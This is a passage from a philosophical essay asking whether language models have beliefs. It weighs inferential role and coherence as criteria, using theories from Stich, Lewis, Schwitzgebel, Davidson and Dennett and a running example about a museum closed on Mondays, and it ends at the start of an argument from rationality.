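# Inferential Role and Coherence as Criteria for Attributing Beliefs to Language Models

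## What is a belief, and what would it be for a language model to have one?

Philosophers use the word "belief" for the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be the case. A belief doesn't require conviction or reflection. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person is thinking about very few of her beliefs at any one time.

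The content of a belief is a proposition, which is what a declarative sentence expresses. A proposition can be true or false, and different sentences can express the same one, as "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" do. People can take different attitudes to the same proposition. For example, one person believes that it will rain, another hopes that it will, and a third merely imagines it.

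Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text on almost any subject, much of it true, and their users readily say that a model thinks or believes something. Whether this is literally correct is disputed, and part of the dispute concerns inference. A person who believes something normally draws its obvious consequences, rejects what contradicts it and relies on it when another question depends on it. If believing partly consists in doing these things, then whether a language model believes a claim depends on what it does besides stating the claim.

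A user asks a language model about a museum, and the model answers, "The museum is closed on Mondays." The user then says that today is Monday and asks whether to go today. The model might reply that the museum will be closed and suggest tomorrow. It might instead recommend a visit and add a tip about the café. Or it might recommend the visit, then correct itself and advise against going once the user repeats that the museum is closed on Mondays. The model makes the same claim in all three cases, but only in the first does it use that claim to answer the second question without a reminder. The third case is the hardest to describe. The model may have believed the claim all along and failed to make the connection, or it may not have believed it until the user repeated it.

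A set of propositions entails another proposition if that proposition must be true whenever all the propositions in the set are true. "The museum is closed on Mondays" and "Today is Monday" together entail "The museum is closed today". Most people find this entailment obvious, meaning they can recognise it in one easy step, though philosophers disagree about what counts as easy. The advice to stay at home also depends on the user wanting to get inside, so it does not follow by logic alone. Someone who only wants to photograph the façade can go on a Monday.

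A set of propositions is consistent if they can all be true together, so a model that asserts both premises and then "The museum is open today" has asserted an inconsistent set. Closure requires believers to believe whatever their beliefs entail. Anyone who imposes this requirement has to state which entailments it covers, because nobody believes all the remote consequences of what they believe.

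Belief also comes in degrees. A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0, for certainty that a proposition is false, to 1, for certainty that it is true. We can interpret the number through bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if it is open, so her credence that it is open is 0.75. The rules of probability then require her credence that it is closed to be 0.25. Coherence covers all these ways in which attitudes can fit together: consistency, closure, obedience to the probability rules, and giving the same answer when someone rephrases the question. A system can satisfy one of these and fail another. For example, a model might answer "closed on Mondays" however the user words the question, but still recommend the Monday visit. Its answers are stable across paraphrases, but it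 fails closure.

### Saying, storing and carrying information

A person can believe something without saying it, as a Muscovite in 1937 could believe that Stalin's purges were wrong and keep quiet about it. It is also possible to say a sentence without having the belief it expresses. A small child, for example, can say "Daddy is a doctor" well before she understands what she is saying.

A person can probably believe a claim without storing it separately. Someone who believes that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end, and her brain is unlikely to hold a separate record of each. Philosophers who think beliefs are stored records therefore usually allow for implicit beliefs, which a person can quickly derive from her stored records. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, quickness is a matter of degree, so there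 is no sharp line between what she implicitly believes and what she does not.

A thing can also store claims or carry information without believing anything. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) begins with a quick argument that language models have beliefs, which it criticizes as too simple. The argument is that a model can tell us the capital of France, so it knows the capital, and to know something is to believe it. But we can also learn about the world from a dictionary, and the dictionary knows nothing. We can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but it would be a mistake to credit the snow with knowledge of wildlife.

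The distinction matters in practice for researchers who study the insides of language models. They often use a probe, a small separate model trained to read some property from a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, Millière and Buckner (2026) explain the method with grammatical number. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is". If a probe can recover from the activations that the subject is plural, the model carries that information, but it might not use it. To find out, researchers interfere with the information. When one group erased number information from a model's activations, the model became worse at matching verbs to subjects, which is strong evidence that it had been using the information. Similarly, a probe that detected the Monday closing in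 a model would not show whether the model would use it in giving advice.

People also use representations when they imagine, so using a representation is not enough for believing it. A man who believes he is head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake if he isn't, but a man who only imagines it has not. Hofweber and colleagues follow a long philosophical tradition in holding that what distinguishes belief is that being false is enough to make it defective.

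### Four families of theory

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a belief, and most of their answers belong to one or more of four families.

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react and reason as a believer typically would. A believer tends to agree when someone states the claim, to be surprised on finding it false, to rely on it in her plans, and to accept a further claim once someone shows her that it follows. Her inner workings matter only because they underlie these dispositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Even if we have no idea what is in his head, it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

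No belief determines behaviour by itself, which is an old difficulty for the view. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also minds getting wet and thinks an umbrella will keep her dry. One bad answer to the museum question is therefore inconclusive. A dispositionalist would want many conversations, with varied wording and stakes, and would ask whether the replies as a whole fit the pattern. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, counts dispositions to feel and think as well as to behave.

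Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning what produces it and what it produces together with other states. Something is a hard drive because of how it interacts with the rest of a computer, whatever it is made of, and functionalists think the same is true of belief. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides the role into inputs (evidence typically produces a belief), outputs (beliefs and desires together produce action) and an internal part (a believer treats the claim as true wherever it bears on her reasoning). A belief can result from inference as well as lead to it. Someone who believes one claim, believes that it implies a second, and thinks about both will typically come to believe the second, unless she is already committed to its being false. In a language model, a functionalist would look for a state that is produced by information about opening hours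 and combines with the date to yield the right advice.

Interpretationists hold that a system believes whatever is attributed to it by the interpretation that makes the best rational sense of its behaviour. The view's best-known defenders are Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. Dennett pointed out that we mostly predict one another by attributing beliefs and desires and then expecting rational conduct, which he called taking the intentional stance. On his account, a system has beliefs if its behaviour is hard to predict from its physics or design but falls into a simple pattern once we take that stance. He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated chess computer would meet this condition. For a language model, an interpretationist would ask whether attributing the belief that the museum is closed on Mondays helps to predict the model's replies. In the case of the model that needed a reminder,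 the interpretation that it believed the claim but overlooked it may be no better than the interpretation that it had no settled belief. Dennett and Davidson both hold that in such a case there may be no fact about which interpretation is correct.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an internal representation of it that the system stores or uses in the way proper to belief. Jerry Fodor took these representations to be sentences in an inner language of thought. Philosophers often describe such a sentence as being in the "belief box", a metaphor meaning that it is available for inference and planning. A representationalist might search a model for its representation of the closing day, alter it, and see whether the advice changes to match. Fodor would have required more, including that the representations have parts that can recombine, so that a system able to think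 that Jerry loves Paul could also think that Paul loves Jerry. Shevlin (2026) notes in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* that, on a theory like Fodor's, a system's behavior could make sense in terms of beliefs even if it had none.

The families overlap. Fodor was both a functionalist and a representationalist, and Dennett combined functionalism with interpretationism. All four families also allow inference a role, and much of their disagreement about machines is about whether to look for it in a pattern of replies or in the internal states that produce them.

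### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple computing units joined by connections. Numbers called weights set the strength of these connections. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, it predicts the next token at each point in a body of text, often trillions of words long, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations and then on people's rankings of its answers, so that it favours replies that people judge helpful, honest and harmless.

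Hofweber and colleagues think that this further training matters for belief. Pretraining favours internal states that help to predict text, whether or not they are true. A base model might well form a picture of the world because doing so improves its predictions, but a less accurate picture that was simpler and predicted the text better would not be a mistake by the standard of pretraining. They conclude that base models as such do not generally have beliefs, while a model trained with feedback rewarding truthfulness might. They object to their own proposal that human raters can only reward what they themselves take to be true. This is a fair worry, but a similar one applies to people, who also learn from how things appear to them. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that developers trained it to predict them.

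The weights normally stay fixed while the model talks to users, but the context changes. The context is the text that the model is processing in the current conversation, including the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. The model can therefore get the museum's hours from its weights, which may store them because they appeared in the training text, or from the context, if the user pasted in the museum's web page. Once the model has written "The museum is closed on Mondays", that sentence is in the context, wherever the information came from.

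To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The pick usually involves chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose the model is asked whether a museum is open, and "closed" has a probability of 80 per cent and "open" has the other 20. If the software draws in those proportions, about one reply in five will be "open", and someone who sees a single reply cannot tell whether it was typical. The 80 per cent is the probability of a word in a text, and further argument is needed to treat it as the model's credence, or degree of belief, that the museum is closed.

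Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This text joins the context, so a model can write down the closing day, then the date, and continue from both. Models that do this solve problems they could not solve in a single pass. But Millière and Buckner report evidence that the validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, so a valid written inference does not prove that the model used it to reach its answer.

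### The weights, the conversation and the character

"What the model believes" is ambiguous. It could mean what the weights believe, but the same weights can serve thousands of conversations at once. If a user writes in one conversation that the museum has moved its closing day from Monday to Tuesday, the model then answers "Tuesday" in that conversation and "Monday" in all the others. If the weights are the believer, then either they hold both views or the Tuesday claim is just information in the context and not one of their beliefs.

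The puzzle goes away if each conversation has its own believer, because then only one of those believers has heard the news. Chalmers takes a position of this kind in a seminar talk, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that users talk to a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. He credits this entity with "quasi-beliefs". Many such believers would be short-lived. Shevlin points out that much of what a model picks up from a user lasts only for that conversation, or stays with that user's account if the system has a memory, whereas a person can learn something in a moment and keep it for good.

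We might also attribute beliefs to the character a model plays. A user can ask a model to play a tour guide who is convinced that the museum never closes, and the model may then recommend Monday visits. Murray Shanahan and colleagues, whose proposal Shevlin discusses, suggest treating all dialogue with a model as role play, with the helpful assistant as one more role. They offer this as a useful way of talking, without making strong claims about what happens inside the model. It suits some odd episodes well. In 2025, Anthropic had a copy of its model Claude run a vending machine business in its offices, and the copy announced that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. We can treat this announcement as part of a role without attributing a belief about the blazer to the model's weights.

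Shevlin objects that role play normally has a player. An actor's real beliefs and intentions explain the actor's rage on stage, so if a model has no beliefs at all, something else must explain why it stays in character. The training text may be enough to explain how base models behave, since their tone and personality drift as they go. But assistants keep up one character while taking in new information and acting on it, which Shevlin thinks is hard to explain without some genuine beliefs, if only minimal ones.

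In the museum case, the candidates can diverge within a few lines. The weights may store that the museum is closed on Mondays, the conversation may contain a user's correction, and the character may be a guide who ignores both. A model that recommends a Monday visit could be failing to use what its weights store, going by what the user told it, or playing the guide well, and we can't tell which from the recommendation alone.

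## Why would a claim have to be used in inference to count as believed?

A language model can use the information that a subject is plural to choose "are" over "is", but it would be odd to say that the model believes the subject is plural. This has little to do with its being a machine, since people also choose verbs using grammatical information that most of them could not state and have no opinions about. That information affects what they say, as their beliefs do, but it does not seem to be among their beliefs.

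### Information with only one job

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) calls the psychological states that hold such information "subdoxastic". They help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs themselves ("doxastic" means "having to do with belief"). For example, an English speaker who hears a new sentence can tell at once that it is grammatical, but she can't say how she reached that judgment. Plausibly, some mechanism in her used stored information about English grammar. Stich thinks it is intuitively obvious that she doesn't believe those stored rules, and he sets out to explain why.

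Part of Stich's explanation is that she has no conscious access to them. The other part is that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other given suitable further beliefs, while a subdoxastic state combines with very little in inference.

In one of his examples, slightly expanded here, a student's language mechanism stores a grammatical rule, r. The student reads an article and comes to believe that if r is correct, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. Both premises are now in her head, but she doesn't draw the obvious conclusion, because r is not available to whatever part of her mind reasons about Chomsky. Then a lecturer persuades her that r is correct. Her language mechanism stores just what it stored before, but now she concludes that Chomsky is mistaken. She would have drawn the same conclusion if the lecturer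 had persuaded her of a false rule. To draw it, she had to believe the rule, and having it stored in her language mechanism was not enough.

Subdoxastic states are also hard to produce by inference from beliefs. In experiments by Béla Julesz, people looked at two copies of a pattern of random dots, one with each eye. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, they saw that section float in front of the rest or sink behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the shift. A person could come to believe that a dot falls slightly nearer the nose on one retina than on the other by reading an instrument, hearing it from someone she trusts, or inferring it from almost any other belief and a conditional that links the two. Forming that belief would not put her visual system into the state that registers the shift.

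Stich's remaining example helps separate inference from conscious access. Eckhard Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a young woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men found her more attractive in the retouched photograph but couldn't say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked, so the information wasn't wholly inaccessible to consciousness. But suppose one of the men also believed that her earlobes had been enlarged. He would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features had been enlarged unless he first became aware of the pupils. Stich thinks this isolation from inference makes us reluctant to say that he already believed the pupils were larger.

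This example suggests that inference alone can distinguish some beliefs from other states. That is useful for anyone asking whether language models have beliefs, since there is no agreement about whether they are conscious. Stich does not claim that inference alone is enough in every case. He lists both conscious access and inferential integration, and suspects that they occur together for a reason.

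Stich also denies that taking part in an inference is enough to make a state a belief. Gilbert Harman had argued that perception involves inference even at the level of retinal stimulation, and that these stimulations are beliefs because the perceiver uses them as premises. Stich is willing to accept that perception involves such inferences, but he denies that the stimulations are beliefs. He asks what a belief of this kind would be about. The perceiver has no opinions about her retina, and any other sentence we proposed to express the belief's content would describe a belief that she could neither report nor reason with.

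By this standard, the range of inferences that draw on a piece of information matters more than whether the information is used. A language model's information that "keys" is plural would look more like a belief if it helped the model both to choose verbs and to infer that two people might each hold a key. If it helped only with choosing verbs, it would belong with the stored rules of grammar. Stich doesn't specify how many inferences are enough, and there is probably no exact number.

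### Reusing the parts of a thought

If beliefs had no parts in common, it would be hard to understand how they could combine so freely. Someone who believes that the museum is closed on Mondays, and that whatever is closed on Mondays is open on Sundays, can infer that the museum is open on Sundays. To do so, she has to take the concept of the museum from the first belief and use it in a thought she may never have had.

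The philosopher Gareth Evans made a related ability a condition of having thoughts at all. In the version of his generality constraint that *The generality of particular thought* discusses, anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must be able to think that *a* is *G*, that *a* is *H* and so on. She must also be able to think that *b* is *F*, that *c* is *F* and so on. For example, a person who can think that the museum is closed should be able to think that the museum is crowded, if she knows what it is to be crowded, and that the library is closed, if she knows of the library. The constraint applies only over some reasonable range, so she needn't be able to think that the museum is a prime number.

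The constraint helps explain what is missing when a small child says "Daddy is a doctor" without understanding it. If she can't think of anyone else as a doctor, or wonder whether her aunt is one, it is doubtful that she has a thought about doctors that she could believe.

But the constraint applies to imagining and hoping as much as to believing, and it requires the ability to have further thoughts, not the ability to infer them, so it can't show that belief requires inference. At most, it describes what a thinker needs to be capable of inferences as varied as those Stich has in mind. *The generality of particular thought* also objects to two arguments for a strong form of the constraint and defends a weaker one. On a weak enough version, a thinker could have some odd gaps in what she can recombine and still have the thoughts she appears to have.

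### Defining a state by its role

David Lewis made inference part of the definition of belief. His *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) proposed a general method for defining things by what they do, and introduced it with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. X fired three shots, Y set a time bomb, and so on. The guests have never heard these names, but they can follow him because "X" simply means whoever did the things that the story says X did. He could have told the same story without the names by saying, "There are three people such that the first fired the shots, the second set the bomb..." If Plum, Peacock and Mustard turn out to have done these things, and no other three people did, the guests must conclude that X is Plum.

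Lewis suggests that we treat words for mental states like the detective's letters. The story is the collection of platitudes that everyone knows about how these states relate to perception, to action and to one another. A theory small enough to write out might have four:

- Reading the notice at the museum tends to cause the belief that it is closed on Mondays.
- Looking at a calendar on a Monday tends to cause the belief that today is Monday.
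- These two beliefs together tend to cause the belief that the museum is closed today.
- The belief that the museum is closed today, together with the desire to see the paintings, tends to cause a person to put off her visit.

We can now replace each mental state with a variable. There are states x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄ such that reading the notice tends to cause x₁, looking at the calendar tends to cause x₂, x₁ and x₂ together tend to cause x₃, and x₃ and x₄ together tend to cause a person to put off her visit. Philosophers call this a Ramsey sentence, after Frank Ramsey. It contains no words for mental states. In symbols it is ∃x₁∃x₂∃x₃∃x₄ T(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄), where T stands for the whole description. If exactly one set of four states fits the description, the belief that the museum is closed on Mondays is, by definition, the first of the four.

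The third platitude describes an inference. Without it, x₁ would only be something that reading the notice tends to cause, and tired eyes would fit that description as well as a belief. Four platitudes are still far too few to single out one set of states, so Lewis wants to use all the platitudes there are. For Lewis, states that fit most of the platitudes can be beliefs and desires even if a few of the platitudes are wrong. Similarly, if the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and it was really 11:37, "Y" still refers to Peacock.

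The method leaves open what the states are made of. Lewis expected them to be neural states in human beings, but allowed that other states might play the same roles in other organisms. A pattern of activation in an artificial network could in principle play those roles too, if it had the right causes and effects.

In *The Science of Belief*, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022) contrast two ways of deciding which causes and effects define belief. Lewis relies on common knowledge, while psychofunctionalism leaves the decision to cognitive science. They compare belief to gold, which people could recognize by its look long before chemists discovered what it was, though the chemists' account is the one that counts. Cognitive science can also find effects of belief that common knowledge would not have led us to expect. In one study they describe, people's belief that they were receiving a powerful opioid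 painkiller doubled its effect, while the belief that they were not receiving it abolished the effect, even though they were still being given the drug. On the psychofunctionalist approach, inference belongs in the definition of belief only if psychologists find that it is part of what beliefs do, even if everyone already expects it to be.

### Schwitzgebel's dispositions

Dispositionalists also define belief by what believers do, but they care less about whether each belief corresponds to a separate inner state. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, Schwitzgebel holds that whether someone believes something depends on surface facts, such as how she would act and what she would experience, and not on the state of her neurons or her low-level cognitive architecture.

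His example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this has behavioural dispositions, such as to say so if asked and not to wear them. She has phenomenal dispositions to have certain conscious experiences, such as revulsion at the sight of a pair. She also has cognitive dispositions to enter other mental states, such as to think less of a friend's taste for wearing them and to adopt new beliefs that follow from the one she has.

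So inference is one of the dispositions that make up a belief. This may seem circular, since it explains belief by a disposition to form further beliefs. Schwitzgebel avoids the circle by using Lewis's method. He thinks we could, in principle, replace all the terms for cognitive states with variables at once, leaving a network that we could describe entirely through behaviour and experience.

All of these dispositions hold only if other things are equal. The woman who hates plaid dungarees may say nothing when a sensitive friend shows off a new pair. She might even wear some herself to repel an unwanted suitor. Wearing them for that reason is no evidence against her belief, because someone with the belief would be disposed to do it. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert can spend an evening alone and still be one, because being an extravert depends on how she tends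 to act and feel across many situations. A single inference, whether missed or correct, therefore does not show whether a belief is present.

He defends the account in three ways. His intuitive defence imagines an alien whose internal architecture is as different from ours as possible. It recoils from plaid dungarees, thinks less of people who wear them, and feels and reasons about them as a human who hated them would. Most of us, he suggests, would say that the alien believes they are hideous, but would not say so of a creature with our internal architecture that robustly lacked all those tendencies. The two cases support the idea that these surface tendencies matter more than architecture. We can learn less from them about inference in particular, because the two creatures differ in behaviour and feeling as well as reasoning. A sharper case would be a woman who calls the dungarees hideous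 and shudders at them, but thinks no worse of the taste of people who wear them and expects a pair to make her look better. Few of us would be confident that she believed they were hideous.

Inference has a clearer role in the pragmatic defence. We want to know what people believe because we want to know what they will do, feel and infer. Suppose two friends, Trina and Jordan, have the same dispositions but very different architectures, and we decide that Trina "believes" what Jordan only "schmelieves". We would soon want a third word for what they have in common, and we would use it for everyone whose architecture we had not examined, which is nearly everyone. Schwitzgebel thinks "believe" already is that word, or ought to be. This seems right about what we normally use the word for. If a friend told us the museum was closed on Mondays, but we couldn't count on her to infer anything from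 that, there would be little point in telling other people that she believed it.

Critics say that a proper science of belief should look past patterns of disposition to the mechanisms that produce them. Schwitzgebel doesn't object to studying those mechanisms, but he thinks the findings will be facts about humans or mammals. An account of belief that could also apply to aliens or artificial systems shouldn't rest on details of how humans happen to work. He points out that personality psychologists also study patterns of disposition, and that this doesn't make them unscientific.

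Not all dispositionalists include conscious experience among the dispositions that make up belief. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, call versions that do "wide" and versions that don't "narrow". They say they know of no argument from Schwitzgebel that his wide version explains more than a narrow version with cognitive dispositions would. His pragmatic defence partly answers them, since we care how a friend will feel about her birthday present as well as what she will say. For machines he offers belief*, a notion with the conscious part removed. Both notions include cognitive dispositions, so his uncertainty about machine consciousness doesn't make inference less important.

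### Beliefs with their effects blocked

A woman reads on Friday that the museum is closed on Mondays. On Monday she walks there anyway, and remembers only when she reaches the locked door. It is natural to say that she believed the whole time that it was closed on Mondays, even though during the walk she didn't conclude that it would be closed that day or act accordingly.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) hold in *Against dispositionalism* that believing is a relation to a stored mental representation, which a person can have without accessing it. On their view, the woman had the representation but failed to access it when she planned her morning. Her dispositions to infer and act come from the representation, so an obstacle can suppress its effects without removing the belief.

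Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's main argument against explaining belief by dispositions alone is about causes. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it. Likewise, a disposition to avoid the museum on Mondays can't produce avoidance until some mental event triggers it. They ask what this cause is. If it is a type of brain state, no single type seems to correspond to a given belief. If it is psychological, the obvious candidate is a mental representation, and accepting that makes the dispositionalist a representationalist. They also argue that Schwitzgebel can't simply deny that beliefs are causes, because he accepts that beliefs serve as premises, and inference consists in some beliefs causing another.

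They add experimental evidence that the form of a representation matters. People sort a deck of cards faster, and make fewer mistakes, when told to pick out the spades and clubs than when told to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts. These are the same cards, so the difference presumably comes from how people represent the task. In another experiment, participants read sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8". Flashing a 3 too briefly for them to notice then made an 8 easier to process, but flashing an 8 did not make a 3 easier to process. This suggests that some inference runs automatically on the structure of the premises. It is less clear that the premises were beliefs, because the participants might only have been assuming the rule during the task.

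Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum nonetheless write that there is arguably no better candidate for a constitutive feature of belief than inferential promiscuity. They object that dispositionalists cannot explain it. Crane and Farkas (2022), in *The Limits of the Doxastic*, observe that arguably every theory of lasting belief requires the right dispositions, and that representationalists add a requirement about the mechanism behind them. Dispositionalists and representationalists would disagree about a stored representation that nothing could ever retrieve. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that what is stored is thereby believed, which seems to make this representation a belief. Yet it could never be used in inference, which they consider most characteristic of beliefs.

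Schwitzgebel can also account for the woman at the museum. Paralysis excuses a person from acting on what she believes, and distraction might similarly excuse the woman's failure to draw the conclusion, since she would have drawn it if she had thought of the opening hours. As for causes, he notes that we can say a glass broke because it was fragile without taking fragility to be a hidden part of the glass. That is a fair point about the word "because", but it leaves open what happens inside someone when one belief leads to another.

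Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, also argues that representationalists need to explain which representation is used in any given inference. When the woman turns back, she might be using "The museum is closed on Mondays", "There's no point in coming on a Monday" or "It won't open until tomorrow", and he doubts that we could say which of these near-duplicates she has stored. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that such questions have empirical answers. If a person has stored the claim that there are eight planets and has to infer that there are fewer than 127, then, other things being equal, she should take longer to judge the second claim. They concede that response times also depend on other things, so a slow answer wouldn't settle the question by itself.

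Whichever side is right, a blocked belief is a good explanation only if we have some reason to think there was a block. Otherwise we could excuse any failure of inference this way. In the language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe, we can sometimes see the block plainly. A language agent is a program built around a language model. It saves the agent's observations as sentences in a file and passes the relevant ones to the model when the agent makes plans. Suppose the file contains "The museum is closed on Mondays", but the program fails to retrieve it and the agent plans a Monday visit. We could find the sentence in the file, see that the program missed it, and check that the plan changed once the model received it.

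We cannot look up a claim stored in a chatbot's weights by just opening a file. Suppose a model recommends visiting a museum on a Monday, in a conversation where nobody has mentioned that the museum is closed that day. If the user then mentions the closure and the model changes its advice, this tells us little, because the user has supplied the missing premise. Asking the model to check its advice against the opening hours would be more informative. If it then corrected itself, it would have found the premise on its own, which would make a better case that it had only failed to make the connection.

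### Can two people share a belief?

A museum's curator and a tourist both believe that the museum is closed on Mondays. The curator infers that the cleaners can start on the main hall and that the alarm should stay on. The tourist infers that she should go to the zoo. If the content of a belief depends on all the inferences a person would draw from it, then the curator and the tourist have different beliefs. Hardly anyone would share a belief with anyone else, because no two people have all the same background beliefs to combine it with. The tourist couldn't keep her belief for long either, since each relevant thing she learned would change what she could infer from it.

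This is the problem of holism, which Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised against theories that take the content of a thought to depend on its inferential role. Holism would also make disagreement puzzling, because when one person says that the museum is closed on Mondays and another denies it, we normally assume they disagree about the same claim. An obvious response is that only some inferences determine content, such as the inference from "closed" to "not open". Fodor and Lepore doubted that anyone could find a principled way to separate those inferences from the rest.

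A better reply is to separate what makes a state a belief from what makes it a belief about Monday closing. Lewis suggests in a footnote that there is one state of believing, rather than a separate state for every belief, and that it relates people to propositions much as temperature relates objects to numbers. A cup of tea and a bath can have the same temperature and differ in nearly every other way. On this picture, the four-platitude theory was too specific. It should have used something like the general principle that, for any propositions *p* and *q*, someone who believes *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, tends to come to believe *q*. The curator and the tourist can both fit that pattern without drawing any of the same conclusions. Stich's integration requirement is general in the same way, since he requires a belief to be able to combine with a great many others but never specifies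 which.

This reply needs another theory to explain how a state comes to be about the museum and its closing day. If that theory also relies on inference, the problem returns. Fodor himself tried to explain this through causal connections between thoughts and the things they are about. But a criterion for believing can require inference without using it to determine content.

Another reply is that beliefs need only be similar, not exactly the same. Stich proposes that a state represents a proposition to the extent that it resembles the belief in that proposition, in its usual causes, its inferences or its other effects, and that how much resemblance we need depends on our purposes. On a similar approach, we could say that the curator and the tourist believe nearly the same thing. Fodor and Lepore object to replies of this kind that we can't count the inferences two people share until we can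 say that they share some beliefs. This objection is serious if we can use only inference to compare beliefs, but less so if we can also use perception and action, since both women would read the same notice and expect to find the same door locked.

Crane and Farkas suggest a view that makes the problem less pressing. They think a person's unconscious dispositions form one large whole, her Worldview, which does not divide into a separate disposition for each belief we attribute to her. On this view, a belief report is a simplified model of the whole. The same model can fit two very different people, so "She thinks the museum is closed on Mondays" may describe both the curator and the tourist well. But there may be no separate state in either of them that a scientist could identify as that belief.

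## Is coherence a condition for having beliefs or a standard for judging them?

Suppose a language model tells a user that the museum is closed every Monday and, three lines later, that it is open seven days a week. We could say that the model has contradictory beliefs and ought to give one up. That treats consistency as a norm for judging the beliefs it has. We could also say that the model has no belief about the opening hours, because a system that says both things hasn't settled on either. That treats consistency as a constitutive condition, which a state must meet to be a belief.

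If a language model contradicts itself, we might conclude that it has bad beliefs or that it has none, and these conclusions are easily confused. The first assumes that the model has beliefs, while the second requires some further reason to think that a believer couldn't contradict itself in this way.

Hofweber and colleagues, in a paper they revised in November 2025, distinguish between being arational and being irrational. A toaster is arational because norms of rationality don't apply to it, whereas a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because she breaks norms that do apply to her. Calling a model irrational therefore implies that it has beliefs, or at least states of a similar kind. One could also hold that a believer must be subject to these norms but need not obey them, so that obeying them is part of having good beliefs rather than a condition for having any.

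### Making sense of a stranger

Davidson's argument for a rationality condition begins with the problem of interpreting someone whose language we don't know. A traveller hears a man say something in front of a locked museum. She could work out what his words mean from what he believes, or the reverse, but she knows neither. Davidson proposes that she assume the man's beliefs are mostly true and coherent, and prefer translations that fit this assumption.

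Davidson thought this was more than a useful method. A belief is about the museum partly because of the other beliefs that accompany it. Someone who believes the museum is closed on Mondays normally also believes that it is a building, that people can visit it, and that Monday is a day of the week. If we took away enough of these beliefs, or made them contradict one another, we would lose our reason for saying that the person had a mistaken belief about a museum rather than some other belief, or none.

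Making coherence a condition for having beliefs leaves room for a good deal of irrationality. In *Incoherence and Irrationality* (1985), Davidson discusses people who think, act or feel contrary to their own conception of what is reasonable. Someone who merely disagrees with us about the facts is not irrational in this sense. He holds that anyone who has thoughts is subject to the basic norms of rationality, so we can recognise a lapse only against a largely rational background.

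Dennett reaches a similar conclusion by thinking about prediction. In an example from *True believers* (Dennett, 1981), a woman learns by telephone that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. An eavesdropper predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle in it. A Martian could make the same prediction by calculating the movements of all the particles, but he would find the eavesdropper's success miraculous. She succeeds because she assumes that the husband will do what makes sense given what he believes and wants. Dennett recommends starting from the assumption that a person believes everything her beliefs imply and never contradicts herself, then weakening that assumption as her behaviour requires.

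Neither argument establishes how far we can weaken the assumption before there are no beliefs left to attribute. Henry Jackman points out that people reliably lack both consistency and closure, and that fully achieving them is probably beyond human computational capacity. He thinks that if we had good evidence that someone believed rhubarb was nourishing, a conflict with the non-obvious consequences of her other beliefs would give us little reason to withdraw the attribution. So Davidson's and Dennett's arguments support at most a requirement that a believer avoid obvious contradictions and draw obvious conclusions much of the time. A model could easily meet this requirement despite contradicting itself about one museum. But if its answers about opening hours bore no relation to one another, however we phrased the question, it would not meet the requirement on that subject, though it might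 still have beliefs about chess.

It is also unclear whether the arguments for requiring coherence establish a condition on having beliefs or only on finding out about them. Dennett contrasts two views of what it is to have a particular belief. It might be like having a particular virus, which is an objective matter of what is inside the person, or like having style or talent, which depends partly on what we are interested in. If belief is like a virus, the interpreter's assumption of rationality may be only a good diagnostic rule, just as a doctor may need to look for a fever to find an infection even though a patient can be infected without a fever.

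On these arguments, rationality is constitutive of belief only if having a belief is nothing more than fitting the best rationalising interpretation. Representationalists deny this, since they can allow for a mind that has stored many contradictory sentences in its belief box. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore discuss a later passage in which Dennett describes an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, although in practice we can't do without talk of them. If that is right, the rationality requirement is a rule for how we talk about beliefs. But Dennett also held that this talk describes real patterns, and that someone who failed to see them, like the Martian, would be missing something.

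### The argument from rationality

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, use the idea that thinkers are by nature rational to argue against machine thought. As Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set it out in *How LLMs Might Think*, the argument has two premises:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
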